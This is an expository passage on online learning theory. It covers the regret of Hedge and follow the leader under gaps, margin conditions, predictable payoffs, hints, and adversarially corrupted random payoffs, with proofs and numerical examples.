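Pseudo-regret is highest, at about 26.5, when Δ is near 0.0125. Below that, the learner often picks the worse action but loses little by it. Above it, the learner finds the better action well before the game ends. Expected regret stays near 40 for tiny gaps because it compares the learner with whichever action happened to earn more, and that action's total includes luck. Once the gap is large enough to detect, the two measures nearly agree. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) shows that they differ by at most 1.1/Δ when T is at least 4(ln N)/Δ².

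With N actions, the learner needs on the order of (ln N)/Δ² rounds to find the best one. If Δ is below √(ln N / T), the T rounds end before the learner can find it, and pseudo-regret is at most ΔT, which is less than √(T ln N). If Δ is larger, pseudo-regret is at most of order (ln N)/Δ, which is also at most of order √(T ln N). The hardest gap is therefore about √(ln N / T), where the two bounds meet.

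Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that no algorithm can improve on the order (ln N)/Δ for all distributions with gap Δ. Their adversary picks one of N ≥ 4 actions at random and gives it a coin that pays 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ, where Δ < 1/4. All other actions have fair coins. Each round provides at most 4Δ² units of information about which action is special (measured by relative entropy), so (ln N)/(16Δ²) rounds provide at most (ln N)/4. Identifying one action among N takes about ln N. By Fano's inequality, which turns this shortage of information into a probability of error, the learner has at least a 1/4 chance of playing wrong actions in half of those rounds or more. Multiplying the pieces gives

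pseudo-regret ≥ (ln N)/(256Δ)

for at least one choice of the special action, provided that T is at least (ln N)/(16Δ²). Setting Δ = ¼√(ln N / T) turns the right-hand side into √(T ln N)/64, which is the worst-case lower bound again with a smaller constant.

Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, use the same argument with fair coins replaced by payoffs that can occasionally be enormous, such as returns on financial assets. They assume only that the average of |payoff|^(1+a) is bounded, for some a between 0 and 1. The lower bound on regret is then of order (ln N)/Δ^(1/a), and an algorithm given a and the bound on that average attains it. At a = 1 this is the usual (ln N)/Δ, but at a = 1/2 halving the gap quadruples the regret, because rare extreme payoffs can make a small difference in means take much longer to detect.

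### Hedge with a falling learning rate

A learner who isn't sure that the payoffs are random cannot safely use follow the leader. Hedge is safe, but its learning rate is tuned for the worst case and seems too low for Hedge to benefit from a gap. Whether Hedge does benefit depends on how the rate is set.

If the learner knows Δ, a constant rate is enough. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, give a short proof as a warm-up to their study of random payoffs that an adversary has partly corrupted. Measuring every payoff relative to the best action's leaves Hedge's play unchanged, and a standard bound then limits regret to (ln N)/η plus η times the sum of the squared payoff differences from the best action, weighted by the learner's probabilities. No squared difference exceeds 1, and a wrong action costs at least Δ on average, so the expected sum is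 at most R/Δ, where R is the pseudo-regret. Hence

R ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/Δ)·R,

and η = Δ/2 gives R ≤ 4(ln N)/Δ. The learner's own regret appears on the right-hand side, so a learner that makes few mistakes also has a small bound.

Without knowledge of Δ, the learner can use the falling rate from the worst-case analysis, η_t = 2√((ln N)/t). Mourtada and Gaïffas proved that for N ≥ 3 the same algorithm, with no change, has pseudo-regret of at most

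(4 ln N + 25)/Δ

on independent payoffs with gap Δ, for every T. Their proof splits the game at t₀ = 8(ln N)/Δ². Up to t₀, the worst-case guarantee limits regret to √(t₀ ln N), which is of order (ln N)/Δ. After t₀, the best action very probably leads each of the others by at least Δt/2. Multiplied by η_t, this lead becomes Δ√(t ln N), so the weight of a wrong action relative to the best one is at most exp(−Δ√(t ln N)). At t₀ that is already small enough to outweigh the number of wrong actions, and the sum over all later rounds is of order 1/Δ.

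The proof works because, whatever the gap Δ, the best action's lead exceeds the noise after about (ln N)/Δ² rounds, and at about the same time the lead becomes large enough for the decreasing learning rate to move most of the probability to that action. The argument also works without independence, with an extra term of order (1/Δ) ln(1/Δ) in the bound, as long as the best action's expected payoff in every round, given all earlier rounds, is at least Δ higher than any other action's.

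The constants in the theorem are loose. For ten actions and Δ = 0.1, it gives a bound of 342, which is below the worst-case guarantee only after some 51,000 rounds. Hedge does much better. On the biased coin with Δ = 0.1, its pseudo-regret is 10.9 by a normal approximation, about twice that of follow the leader. Mourtada and Gaïffas simulated ten actions with mean losses of 0.3 for the best, 0.4 for two others and 0.5 for the remaining seven. Averaged over 50 runs, the regret of Hedge with the falling rate levelled off close to that of follow the leader and AdaHedge.

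A constant rate tuned to T fails even when there is no noise at all. Let one action pay 1 and the others 0 in every round, so that Δ = 1. Hedge moves most of its probability to the best action only after a lead of about (ln N)/η, and with η of order √((ln N)/T) this takes on the order of √(T ln N) rounds. Restarting Hedge in periods of doubling length has the same problem, since the learner must find the best action anew in each period. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is as follows:

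| Algorithm | Regret at Δ = 1 |
|---|---|
| Follow the leader | 0.5 |
| Hedge, falling rate | 1.1 |
| Hedge, constant rate | 30 |
| Hedge, restarts | 94 |

On the biased coin with Δ = 0.1, the constant rate gives a pseudo-regret of 32. Mourtada and Gaïffas recommend the falling rate even to a learner who knows T, although its worst-case guarantee is weaker. The table supports this recommendation unless the learner has reason to expect adversarial payoffs.

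### Near-ties without noise

The gap is an imperfect measure of difficulty. If action A pays exactly 0.1 more than action B in every round, follow the leader identifies A after one round and has regret of at most 0.1. Hedge with the falling rate has regret of about 6, because it responds to a lead only when the lead is large compared with √t, as if the payoffs were noisy.

*Adaptive Hedge* (2011) reported simulations in which Hedge with a variable learning rate appeared to have bounded regret when there was a clear gap between the best action and the others, years before this was proved. But Hedge did worse than follow the leader when two actions differed only slightly and their payoffs were strongly dependent. Such dependence is common in practice. For instance, two versions of the same classifier with slightly different settings make mostly the same mistakes.

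Mourtada and Gaïffas show that Hedge with the falling rate has regret of order √(T ln N) in an environment without noise if the best action's payoff exceeds the others' by a constant amount of order √((ln N)/T). They also prove that on every distribution with a single best action, the algorithm's pseudo-regret eventually reaches at least 1/Δ, up to a factor that depends only on N, so it cannot benefit from any other regularity in the payoffs.

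The Bernstein condition, also called a margin condition, measures what Hedge misses. Let i* be the best action, and write D_i for u_t(i*) − u_t(i), its advantage over action i in round t. The condition holds with exponent κ between 0 and 1 and constant B if, for every action i,

E[D_i²] ≤ B · (E[D_i])^κ.

An action that is nearly as good as the best on average must then also have nearly the same payoff in most rounds. The condition always holds with κ = 0 and B = 1. A gap of Δ implies it with κ = 1 and B = 1/Δ, since D_i² is at most 1 and E[D_i]/Δ is at least 1 for every wrong action. But with κ = 1 it can also hold for a much smaller B, or without any gap. The condition comes from statistics. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) credits Bartlett and Mendelson with showing that it is sufficient for fast rates when losses are bounded.

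Suppose spam filters each earn 1 for a correct decision, and the best filter always picks the more likely label, which is correct with probability 0.9 for every message. Another filter disagrees with it on 1% of messages. Then E[D_i²] is 0.01, and E[D_i] is 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.008. The gap Δ equals E[D_i], so 1/Δ is 125. But the ratio E[D_i²]/E[D_i] is 1.25 no matter how rarely the filters disagree, so the condition holds with κ = 1 and B = 1.25.

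### Rates between √T and a constant

To exploit the condition, an algorithm needs a regret bound that shrinks when its payoffs are close to those of the best action. Several adaptive algorithms guarantee, up to constant factors,

R_T ≤ √( (ln N) · Σ_t ⟨u_t, e* − x_t⟩² ) + ln N,

where e* is the strategy that always plays the best action. Let r be the expected regret per round against that action. The Bernstein condition limits the average squared difference to B·r^κ, because the learner's strategy is a mixture of actions that each satisfy it. Leaving out constants and the last term, the bound becomes

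r ≤ √( B(ln N)/T ) · r^(κ/2).

Solving for r and multiplying by T gives

R ≤ (B ln N)^(1/(2−κ)) · T^((1−κ)/(2−κ)).

The exponent of T is 1/2 at κ = 0, 1/3 at κ = 1/2, 1/5 at κ = 3/4 and zero at κ = 1. In the spam example, the bound is of order 1.25 ln N, while a bound based on the gap is of order 125 ln N.

Koolen, Grünwald and van Erven (2016), in *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning*, proved these rates both on average and with high probability for Squint, an algorithm that tunes itself without knowing κ or B. For Squint, ln N is replaced by ln N + ln ln T, so its regret at κ = 1 is not quite constant. Its regret stays close to order √T in the worst case. Results from statistics suggest that no algorithm can achieve a better power of T in general.

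Koolen and colleagues also construct an environment for each value of κ. For κ = 1/2, the best action always pays 1/2. Every other action has a parameter δ and pays 1/2 − δ with probability (1 + δ³)/2 and 1/2 + δ otherwise. Its mean is δ⁴ lower than the best action's, and the squared difference between their payoffs is always δ², the square root of δ⁴. The set includes actions with δ arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed gap separates the best action's mean from all the others.

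A rough calculation explains the rate T^(1/3). Detecting a difference in means of δ⁴ in noise of size δ takes about (δ/δ⁴)² = 1/δ⁶ rounds. In a million rounds, the learner can therefore rule out actions with δ well above 0.1, but not those below it. Playing an action with δ = 0.1 in every round gives a regret of 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100, which is T^(1/3), compared with 1,000 for the worst-case order √T.

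Intermediate exponents also arise in classification. Suppose that the best action is the classifier that always picks the likelier label, and let M be the difference between the probabilities of the two labels for a random input. Mourtada and Gaïffas cite a result that if the probability of M ≤ s is at most of order s^b, then κ = b/(b + 1). If M is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two labels are almost equally likely for only a few inputs. In this case b = 1, so κ = 1/2 and regret is again of order T^(1/3). If M never falls below some positive level, as with the spam filters, κ is 1.

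With infinitely many actions, follow the leader can fail even where the condition holds. If infinitely many of the actions in the example have δ above some fixed level, there will always be some that by luck have received their higher payoff in every round so far. Follow the leader picks one of these and loses at least a fixed amount on average in each round, so its regret is linear. Squint avoids this by starting with unequal weights, so that an action with a small initial weight needs a longer lucky run to gain much probability.

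The condition also gives fast rates for convex losses without curvature. Under the absolute loss |x − z|, choosing z by a fair coin flip forces regret of order √T. Koolen and colleagues show that if z instead has a probability density of at least m everywhere on [0,1], the condition holds with κ = 1 and B = 1/(2m). The universal method MetaGrad then has expected regret of order log T against the guess that is best on average. Each loss is still a pair of straight lines, but the kinks lie at different places, so the average loss is curved, with a single lowest point.

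## Payoffs that are predictable, nearly constant or slowly changing

Coin tosses force regret of order √T because no learner can predict them. Many payoffs are easier to predict because they stay near a fixed level, drift slowly or repeat in cycles. Suppose the learner has a forecast m_t of the payoff vector u_t before each round, and let Q = Σ_t ‖u_t − m_t‖² be the total squared error. The learner can keep its regret to order √Q. This bound holds for any sequence of payoffs, random or not, and requires no gap between the best action and the others.

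### Treating the forecast as a past payoff

In round t, FTRL plays the x that maximizes ⟨U_{t−1}, x⟩ − ψ(x)/η. The optimistic version adds the forecast to the past payoffs and maximizes

⟨U_{t−1} + m_t, x⟩ − ψ(x)/η.

For Hedge, this means playing action i with probability proportional to exp(η(U_{t−1}(i) + m_t(i))). If the forecast is the previous payoff vector, the latest payoffs count twice.

*Online Optimization with Gradual Variations* (2012) introduced a gradient-descent algorithm that uses that forecast. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences*, then allowed any forecast available before the round. They describe the payoffs as a predictable process plus adversarial noise, and want the learner's regret to depend only on the noise. Hannan's lemma suggests that this should be possible, because a learner who can play the leader one round early has no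 regret, and a learner with a correct forecast plays the regularized leader with round t already counted.

### The bound and its proof

Let z_t be the point that maximizes ⟨U_t, x⟩ − ψ(x)/η, and let F_t be the maximum. The point z_{t−1} ignores round t, x_t uses the forecast for it, and z_t uses the true payoffs. As in the analysis of plain FTRL, assume that moving a distance r away from the maximizer lowers the objective by at least r²/(2η). Since z_{t−1} maximizes the old objective,

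F_{t−1} ≥ ⟨U_{t−1}, x_t⟩ − ψ(x_t)/η + ‖x_t − z_{t−1}‖²/(2η).

Since x_t maximizes the objective that includes the forecast,

⟨U_{t−1} + m_t, x_t⟩ − ψ(x_t)/η ≥ ⟨U_{t−1} + m_t, z_t⟩ − ψ(z_t)/η + ‖z_t − x_t‖²/(2η).

On the right of this inequality, the terms before the squared distance equal F_t − ⟨u_t − m_t, z_t⟩. Adding the two inequalities gives

F_t − F_{t−1} ≤ ⟨u_t, x_t⟩ + ⟨u_t − m_t, z_t − x_t⟩ − (‖x_t − z_{t−1}‖² + ‖z_t − x_t‖²)/(2η).

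The inner product of the forecast error with z_t − x_t is at most η‖u_t − m_t‖² + ‖z_t − x_t‖²/(4η), so at least half of each negative term survives. The learner gets from x_{t−1} to x_t by way of z_{t−1}, and therefore

‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖² ≤ 2‖x_t − z_{t−1}‖² + 2‖z_{t−1} − x_{t−1}‖².

Summing over rounds, as for plain FTRL, yields

R_T ≤ (max ψ − min ψ)/η + η Σ_t ‖u_t − m_t‖² − (1/(8η)) Σ_{t≥2} ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖².

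Farina's *Learning in games* (2024) states the bound in this form. The bound comes from *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015), which has 1/(4η) in place of 1/(8η) for FTRL. Rakhlin and Sridharan's earlier result for FTRL had no negative term and required a special kind of penalty.

The term with max ψ − min ψ is the same as for plain FTRL. The sum of squared errors grows as the learner's forecasts get worse. The negative term lowers the bound when the learner's strategy moves, and the analysis of plain FTRL drops it. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (2022) points out that, because of this term, regret could fall substantially when the learner's strategy changes quickly. The negative term matters most when several optimistic learners play each other, but it is also useful for smooth losses.

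Without the credit, the same proof gives a smaller constant:

R_T ≤ (max ψ − min ψ)/η + (η/2)·Q.

For Hedge, the range of the penalty is ln N and the norm is the largest absolute entry. The best learning rate is √(2 ln N / Q), which gives regret of at most √(2Q ln N).

A perfect forecast makes Q zero, so regret is at most (ln N)/η no matter how long the game lasts. A forecast of 1/2 for every payoff leaves Hedge's play unchanged. Its errors are at most 1/2, so Q is at most T/4 and the bound is the usual √((T/2) ln N). The worst forecasts in [0,1] have errors of 1 in every round, so Q = T and the bound is √(2T ln N), which is twice as large.

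The learner does not need to know Q in advance. It can start with a high rate, then halve the rate and restart whenever the running total of squared errors has quadrupled, which worsens only the constant in the regret bound. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) proves a version of the inequality for penalties that change from round to round. This version also covers a rate that falls gradually.

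### Three forecasts, three classical bounds

Several bounds that researchers first proved separately correspond to different choices of m_t.

| Forecast | What the learner pays for | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| No action suffers a loss | Total loss L* of the best action | √(L* ln N) |
| Mean of the past payoffs | Squared deviation from the mean, VAR_T | √VAR_T |
| Previous payoff vector | Variation V_T | √V_T |

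The last two rows leave out factors that depend on the penalty, such as √(ln N) for Hedge.

**No losses.** Forecasting a payoff of 1 for every action doesn't affect Hedge's choices, so this bound applies to plain Hedge. The largest-entry norm is too crude here, because one action that loses 1 in every round makes Q equal to T, even though the learner soon stops playing it. Rakhlin and Sridharan therefore prove a version for Hedge that weights each action's squared error by the learner's probability of playing it. With this forecast the errors are the losses, as in Seldin's lemma for plain Hedge, which gives

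R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2)(L* + R_T).

The best η gives R_T ≤ √(2(L* + R_T) ln N), and solving for R_T gives

R_T ≤ √(2L* ln N) + 2 ln N.

If some action never suffers a loss, regret is at most 2 ln N. In *Extracting Certainty from Uncertainty*, Hazan and Kale credit Freund and Schapire (1997) with the first bound of order √(L* ln N). Freund and Schapire analysed multiplicative weights directly, without forecasts.

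Let VAR_T be the sum of squared distances between the payoff vectors and their mean over the whole game. The learner doesn't know that mean during the game, but it can guess that the next payoff vector will be the mean of the past ones. This is follow the leader under squared loss, which has regret of order log T, so Q exceeds VAR_T by at most order log T.

Hazan and Kale proved the first bound of order √VAR_T, answering a question posed by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz. Their proof uses FTRL with a quadratic penalty and no forecast. The algorithm plays the point of K closest to ηU_{t−1}. When payoffs vary little around a nonzero mean, ηU_{t−1} soon lies far outside K in a nearly constant direction. Moving it further in that direction hardly changes the closest point, so only the part of u_t perpendicular to that direction matters. The length of that part is at most the distance between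 u_t and the running mean. The learner therefore moves little when the variance is low, and regret is at most 16√VAR_T unless the variance is close to zero.

The argument relies on Euclidean geometry and gives a weak bound when there are many actions. Hazan and Kale designed a new form of Hedge for this case, because they found that the existing forms don't achieve the bound they wanted. It lowers each action's total payoff by 4η times the sum of the payoffs' squared deviations from their running mean, which puts erratic actions at a disadvantage. Its regret is at most 8√(VAR ln N) + 10 ln N, where VAR is the highest variance of the leading action at any point in the game, so erratic payoffs from actions that never lead don't affect the bound.

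Hazan and Kale also compare their result with the case of independent random payoffs. If each payoff has variance σ², the natural learner's estimate of the mean is off by about σ/√t after t rounds. Over T rounds these errors add up to about σ√T, which is of order √VAR_T. The bound for adversarial payoffs is therefore no worse, up to a constant, than this learner's regret on random ones.

**The previous payoff.** Setting m_t = u_{t−1} makes Q the variation V_T. Mahdavi (2014), in *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization*, considers this measure more suitable for environments that change gradually, and gives stock prediction as an example. V_T is at most 4·VAR_T, because the squared change between two rounds is at most twice the sum of their squared distances from the mean, and each round takes part in at most two changes. VAR_T has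 no such bound in terms of V_T, because payoffs that drift slowly over a wide range have low variation and high variance.

Syrgkanis and colleagues also analyse forecasts that average the last H payoff vectors. The error of such a forecast is at most the sum of the last H changes, so its squared errors add up to at most about H²·V_T, and the guarantee is weaker by a factor of H. Averaging can still help if each payoff is a slowly moving level plus independent noise of variance v. Using the previous payoff as the forecast then gives a squared error of about 2v, while averaging H payoffs reduces it to about (1 + 1/H)v.

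For data with a cycle of length k, Rakhlin and Sridharan suggest forecasting with the payoff from k rounds earlier, or with an average over past rounds at the same stage of the cycle. They also study learners who must find out during play which forecasting rule to trust. If payoff vectors and forecasts have Euclidean length at most 1, the squared error is exp-concave with α = 1/8. A learner who weights K rules by Hedge with a learning rate of 1/8 and uses the weighted average of their forecasts therefore has a total squared error at most 8 ln K above that of the best rule. For 100 rules, the extra error is at most 37 over any number of rounds.

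### A slow wave and an alternating sequence

Suppose action A pays ½ + ½ sin(2πt/100), action B always pays ½, and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. A's payoff goes through 100 full cycles, so both actions total 5,000. A's squared deviations from its mean add up to 1,250, but V_T is only 4.9 because A's payoff never changes by more than about 0.03 between rounds.

In the alternating sequence, the payoffs are (1,0) in odd rounds and (0,1) in even rounds. The table gives Q and the resulting regret bound for Hedge, √(2Q ln 2), for four forecasts. Each forecast predicts 1/2 until it has the data it needs.

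| Forecast | Slow wave: Q | Slow wave: bound | Alternating: Q | Alternating: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of past payoffs | 1,250 | 42 | 2,500 | 59 |
| Previous payoff | 4.9 | 2.6 | 10,000 | 118 |
| Payoff 2 rounds ago | 20 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Payoff 100 rounds ago | 12.5 | 4.2 | 25 | 5.9 |

On the alternating sequence, the previous payoff is the worst possible forecast because it always predicts the wrong action, and V_T reaches its upper bound of 4·VAR_T. The payoff from two rounds earlier, however, is a perfect forecast from round 3 on.

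The actual regret can be far below these bounds, and even negative. On the wave, optimistic Hedge with the previous payoff as its forecast and η = 0.53 earns about 16 more than either fixed action, while plain Hedge with the same η earns about 16 less. During each wave, A's lead rises to about 16 and then returns to zero. Plain Hedge responds to the lead before the round, but the optimistic version responds to almost exactly the lead after it. The theorem that FTRL with a constant penalty never has negative regret doesn't apply once the learner adds forecasts.

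On the alternating sequence, plain Hedge with the usual learning rate of 0.0235 has a regret of 29. Using the previous payoff to predict the next one raises the regret to 88. If optimistic Hedge instead uses the payoff from two rounds ago as its prediction, with η = 1, it beats the best fixed action by about 1,155.

A learner who played the action with the highest forecast would earn nearly 10,000 on this sequence, compared with 6,155 for optimistic Hedge. But that learner would earn almost nothing if the forecast were the previous payoff. Optimistic Hedge counts the forecast as only one more round of payoffs, which limits both the gain from good forecasts and the loss from bad ones.

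### Why √V_T cannot be improved

A modified coin-tossing adversary shows that the variation bound has the right order. The adversary picks k rounds, no two of them adjacent, and in each one tosses a fair coin to decide which of two actions gets a payoff of 1. In all other rounds, both actions get a payoff of 1/2.

Each toss changes both payoffs by 1/2 when it arrives and by 1/2 again when the payoffs return to normal, so it adds 1/4 + 1/4 to the variation, and V_T = k/2. The quiet rounds add nothing to regret. What remains is the original game with k rounds, in which every learner has expected regret of

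E|S_k|/2 ≈ √(k/(2π)) = √(V_T/π) ≈ 0.56√V_T.

With ten tosses, V_T is 5 and the exact expected regret is 1.23, so every learner has regret of at least 1.23 on some sequence with this variation, even if it is told in advance which rounds contain the tosses. The upper bound for the same variation is 2.6. The construction works whenever V_T is at most about T/4. The adversary could instead toss a coin in every round with smaller stakes, which gives the same ratio of regret to √V_T.

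The same sequences have a variance of at most k/4, so they force regret of about 0.80√VAR_T or more. For the small-loss bound, the adversary gives both actions a payoff of 1 in the quiet rounds. The better action then loses at most k/2, so regret is at least about √(L*/π). With 200 tosses, L* is at most 100 and regret averages 5.6, compared with the upper bound of 12.5 for L* = 100.

### Smooth convex losses

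With convex losses, the learner's linear payoff vector is u_t = −∇ℓ_t(x_t), which changes whenever the learner moves, even if the loss function stays the same. *Regret Bound by Variation for Online Convex Optimization* (2011) set out to extend variation bounds from linear to convex losses. The usual measure is now the gradient variation,

V_T = Σ_{t≥2} max over x of ‖∇ℓ_t(x) − ∇ℓ_{t−1}(x)‖²,

which is zero if the loss function never changes and equals the earlier V_T for linear losses.

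Suppose that every loss is L-smooth, meaning that ‖∇ℓ_t(x) − ∇ℓ_t(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖, and let the forecast be the previous gradient. Its error then has one part from the change of function and another from the learner's own movement:

‖∇ℓ_t(x_t) − ∇ℓ_{t−1}(x_{t−1})‖² ≤ 2‖∇ℓ_t(x_t) − ∇ℓ_{t−1}(x_t)‖² + 2L²‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖².

The credit for movement in the regret bound cancels the part with L² if 2ηL² ≤ 1/(8η), that is, if η ≤ 1/(4L). Apart from a constant for round 1, this leaves

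R_T ≤ (max ψ − min ψ)/η + 2ηV_T,

and the best permitted η gives regret of order √V_T + L. If the losses are all equal, regret is bounded by a constant, as Orabona also shows. The average of the learner's points then comes within order 1/T of the minimum of that single function, where a regret bound of √T would guarantee only 1/√T.

Smoothness is essential for this argument. The function |x| has slope 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, so a learner near the minimum can see its gradient flip in every round, although the function never changes. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Variation Online Adaptivity for Accelerated Optimization with Hölder Smoothness*, cover the cases in between. They assume that gradients at two points differ by at most L_ν‖x − y‖^ν for some ν between 0 and 1, and prove regret of order

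√V_T + L_ν T^((1−ν)/2).

The added term is constant for smooth losses (ν = 1), of order T^(1/4) for ν = 1/2, and of order √T for losses with kinks (ν = 0). The algorithm doesn't need to know ν or L_ν. The same paper applies such bounds to minimizing a single smooth function. If the learner evaluates gradients at weighted averages of its past points, with weights that grow over time, the error falls to order 1/T², the best possible rate.

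A learner can benefit from curvature and low variation together. If the curvature is known, the log T in the bounds for strongly convex and exp-concave losses becomes log V_T. *Adaptivity and Universality*, the 2025 paper that reviewed universal methods, also presents one that achieves these rates without knowing the type of loss. Zhao and colleagues give two versions of it. On general convex losses, the first has regret of order √V_T, which is optimal. The second has an extra factor of √(log V_T), but its bound keeps a term that lowers regret when the learner moves, which is useful in games.

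The optimal version replaces that credit with something that linearization throws away. A smooth convex loss lies above its tangent by at least the squared difference of the gradients divided by 2L. Let x* be the best fixed point. The regret in round t is then lower than its linear version by at least

‖∇ℓ_t(x_t) − ∇ℓ_t(x*)‖²/(2L).

The forecast error ∇ℓ_t(x_t) − ∇ℓ_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) is the sum of three changes in the gradient: from x_t to x* under the current loss, from the current loss to the previous one at x*, and from x* to x_{t−1} under the previous loss. If η is at most of order 1/L, the saving offsets the first and third changes. The gradient variation measures the second, which is a change of loss at a fixed point. The argument doesn't depend on how fast the learner moves.

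That is an advantage for algorithms that switch component learners on and off, since their combined strategy can jump. *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove the first gradient-variation bound that holds on every time interval. On an interval I, regret against the best fixed point for that interval is of order √V_I up to logarithmic factors, and never exceeds order √(|I| log T). Here V_I counts only changes within I. A short period of large changes can raise V_T so much that a bound for the whole game becomes useless, but it doesn't affect the guarantee for quiet intervals before or after it. The algorithm runs at most about log T component learners at a time and evaluates one gradient per round.

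### Hints about direction

In the bounds so far, a forecast is useful only if it is close to u_t. If the learner chooses from the unit ball, much weaker information is enough. Suppose that payoff vectors have length 1 and that before each round the learner receives a hint h_t, of length at most 1, that is positively correlated with u_t, meaning that ⟨u_t, h_t⟩ ≥ α for some α > 0.

For example, if each hint h_t has length 1 and makes an angle of 60° with u_t, then α = 1/2. The forecast error ‖u_t − h_t‖ is 1, the same as for a forecast of zero, so the bound for optimistic FTRL remains of order √T. But Ofer Dekel and colleagues proved in 2017 that such hints allow regret of order (d/α) log T in d dimensions. *Online Learning with Imperfect Hints* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2020) removed the factor d with a simpler algorithm.

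Their idea is to turn the hint into curvature. The learner runs an ordinary algorithm that proposes a point y_t in the ball, and then plays

x_t = y_t + ½(1 − ‖y_t‖²)h_t.

This point is still in the ball, and its payoff is

⟨u_t, y_t⟩ + ½⟨u_t, h_t⟩(1 − ‖y_t‖²).

As a function of y_t, this payoff curves downwards with curvature of at least α. The best fixed point lies on the surface of the ball, where the added term vanishes, so the benchmark is unchanged. The learner therefore faces a strongly convex problem, and gradient descent with steps of 1/(αt) has regret of at most

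(2/α)(1 + ln T).

Over 10,000 rounds with hints at 60°, the regret bound is 41, compared with the minimax value of 100 without hints. For α = 0.1 the bound is 204, so weak hints help only in longer games.

Some hints may be wrong, especially if they come from another learning algorithm. Bhaskara and colleagues reduce the step towards h_t as evidence against the hints accumulates. If B of the hints fail the condition, regret is at most of order

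((1 + √B)/α) · log(1 + T − B),

and it never exceeds order √T. The learner doesn't need to know α or B, and the dependence on B is nearly optimal. *Online Linear Optimization with Many Hints* (2020) considers a learner who receives several sequences of hints, some of them misleading, and wants to do nearly as well as with the best sequence alone.

The hints help only because the ball is round. Let the payoff vector be (1, 1)/√2 or (1, −1)/√2, depending on a fair coin, and let every hint be (1, 0), so that α is about 0.71. If the learner chooses from the square with corners (±1, ±1), it should always set the first coordinate to 1, as the best fixed point does. The second coordinate is then a separate coin-tossing game with expected regret of √(T/π), or 56 over 10,000 rounds, which the hint doesn't reduce. On the unit disc, a learner who always plays (1, 0) has expected regret of only about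 0.35, because a fixed point that tilts towards the side the coin favoured gives up some of the steady payoff. With a finite set of actions and payoffs in [0,1], the hint can be even less informative, since a vector with equal positive entries always points to the same side as the payoff vector but doesn't indicate which action is better. For sets between these extremes, Bhaskara and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds that depend on how round the set is.

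*Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints* (Bhaskara, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) shows that, even on the ball, a learner who may choose when to ask for a hint can achieve regret of order log T with only about √T hints. Far fewer would not be enough against the adversary that tosses a coin to choose between two directions perpendicular to the running sum. The best fixed point then has a payoff of √T, while a learner without hints has an average payoff of zero. A hint can raise the payoff of its round to at most 1, so expected regret with k hints is at least √T − k, which is still of order √T if k is much smaller than √T.

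## Environments that are partly random and partly adversarial

An adversary may alter a few of the randomly drawn payoffs, influence the distribution they come from, or control its own moves only imprecisely. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries*, put such environments into one framework. In each round the adversary picks a probability distribution from a permitted set, and the payoffs are drawn from that distribution. This is the adversarial model when the set contains every distribution, and it gives independent draws when the set contains only one distribution, the same in every round.

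The duality theorem of Abernethy and colleagues also holds in this framework if the permitted sets are convex and compact. Minimax regret is then the maximum of the same expression as before, but over only the random processes that respect the restriction. A restriction therefore lowers the order of regret only if it excludes every process that, like the fair coin, forces regret of order √T.

### Random payoffs that an adversary has altered

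Suppose the payoffs are independent draws with a gap Δ, and an adversary changes some of them before the learner sees them. The corruption level C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any action's payoff. The learner knows neither C nor Δ.

When an adversary alters the payoffs, regret can be measured on either the original payoffs or the altered ones. If malicious users distort the clicks on a site that recommends articles, the original payoffs matter, because the site wants to please its genuine readers. If the adversary interferes with the experts' forecasts, the learner receives the altered payoffs, so those matter instead.

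Amir and colleagues use the original payoffs. Their proof for a known gap, which gave 4(ln N)/Δ without corruption, needs only one change. Hedge's bound applies to the payoffs that the learner sees, and switching between altered and original payoffs changes regret by at most 2C. Hence

R ≤ (ln N)/η + 2C + (η/Δ)·R,

and η = Δ/2 gives R ≤ 4(ln N)/Δ + 4C. Hedge with the falling rate has regret of the same order, (ln N)/Δ + C, without knowing Δ or C.

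No algorithm can avoid the term C. Suppose one of two actions always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, but the adversary makes both appear to pay 1 during the first C rounds. The learner cannot tell them apart during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average.

On the altered payoffs this attack achieves nothing, because both actions really do pay the same in those rounds. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proves that regret on the altered payoffs is at most of order

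(ln N)/Δ + √(C(ln N)/Δ).

To see where the square root comes from, let M be the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays a wrong action. An alteration of size c narrows the best action's advantage by at most 2c, so R ≥ ΔM − 2C. Versions of Hedge that set their learning rate from the observed payoffs guarantee R ≤ √(AM), apart from a small term, with A of order ln N. Substituting M ≤ (R + 2C)/Δ gives R² ≤ (A/Δ)(R + 2C), and therefore

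R ≤ A/Δ + √(2AC/Δ).

Ito proves a bound of the same order for Hedge with the falling learning rate, and a matching lower bound for games long enough that √(T ln N) is not smaller than this bound. The adversary's best attack is to reduce the gap from Δ to √(Δ(ln N)/C) for about C/Δ rounds, which makes the gap just small enough that the learner cannot reliably identify the best action during those rounds. With ten actions, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the gap is 0.015 for 10,000 rounds. Leaving out constants, the regret bound is then 23 + 152 on the altered payoffs and 23 + 1,000 on the original ones.

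Follow the leader is much less robust. If the adversary replaces the payoffs of the first C rounds with the alternating sequence, follow the leader's regret on the altered payoffs is about C/2.

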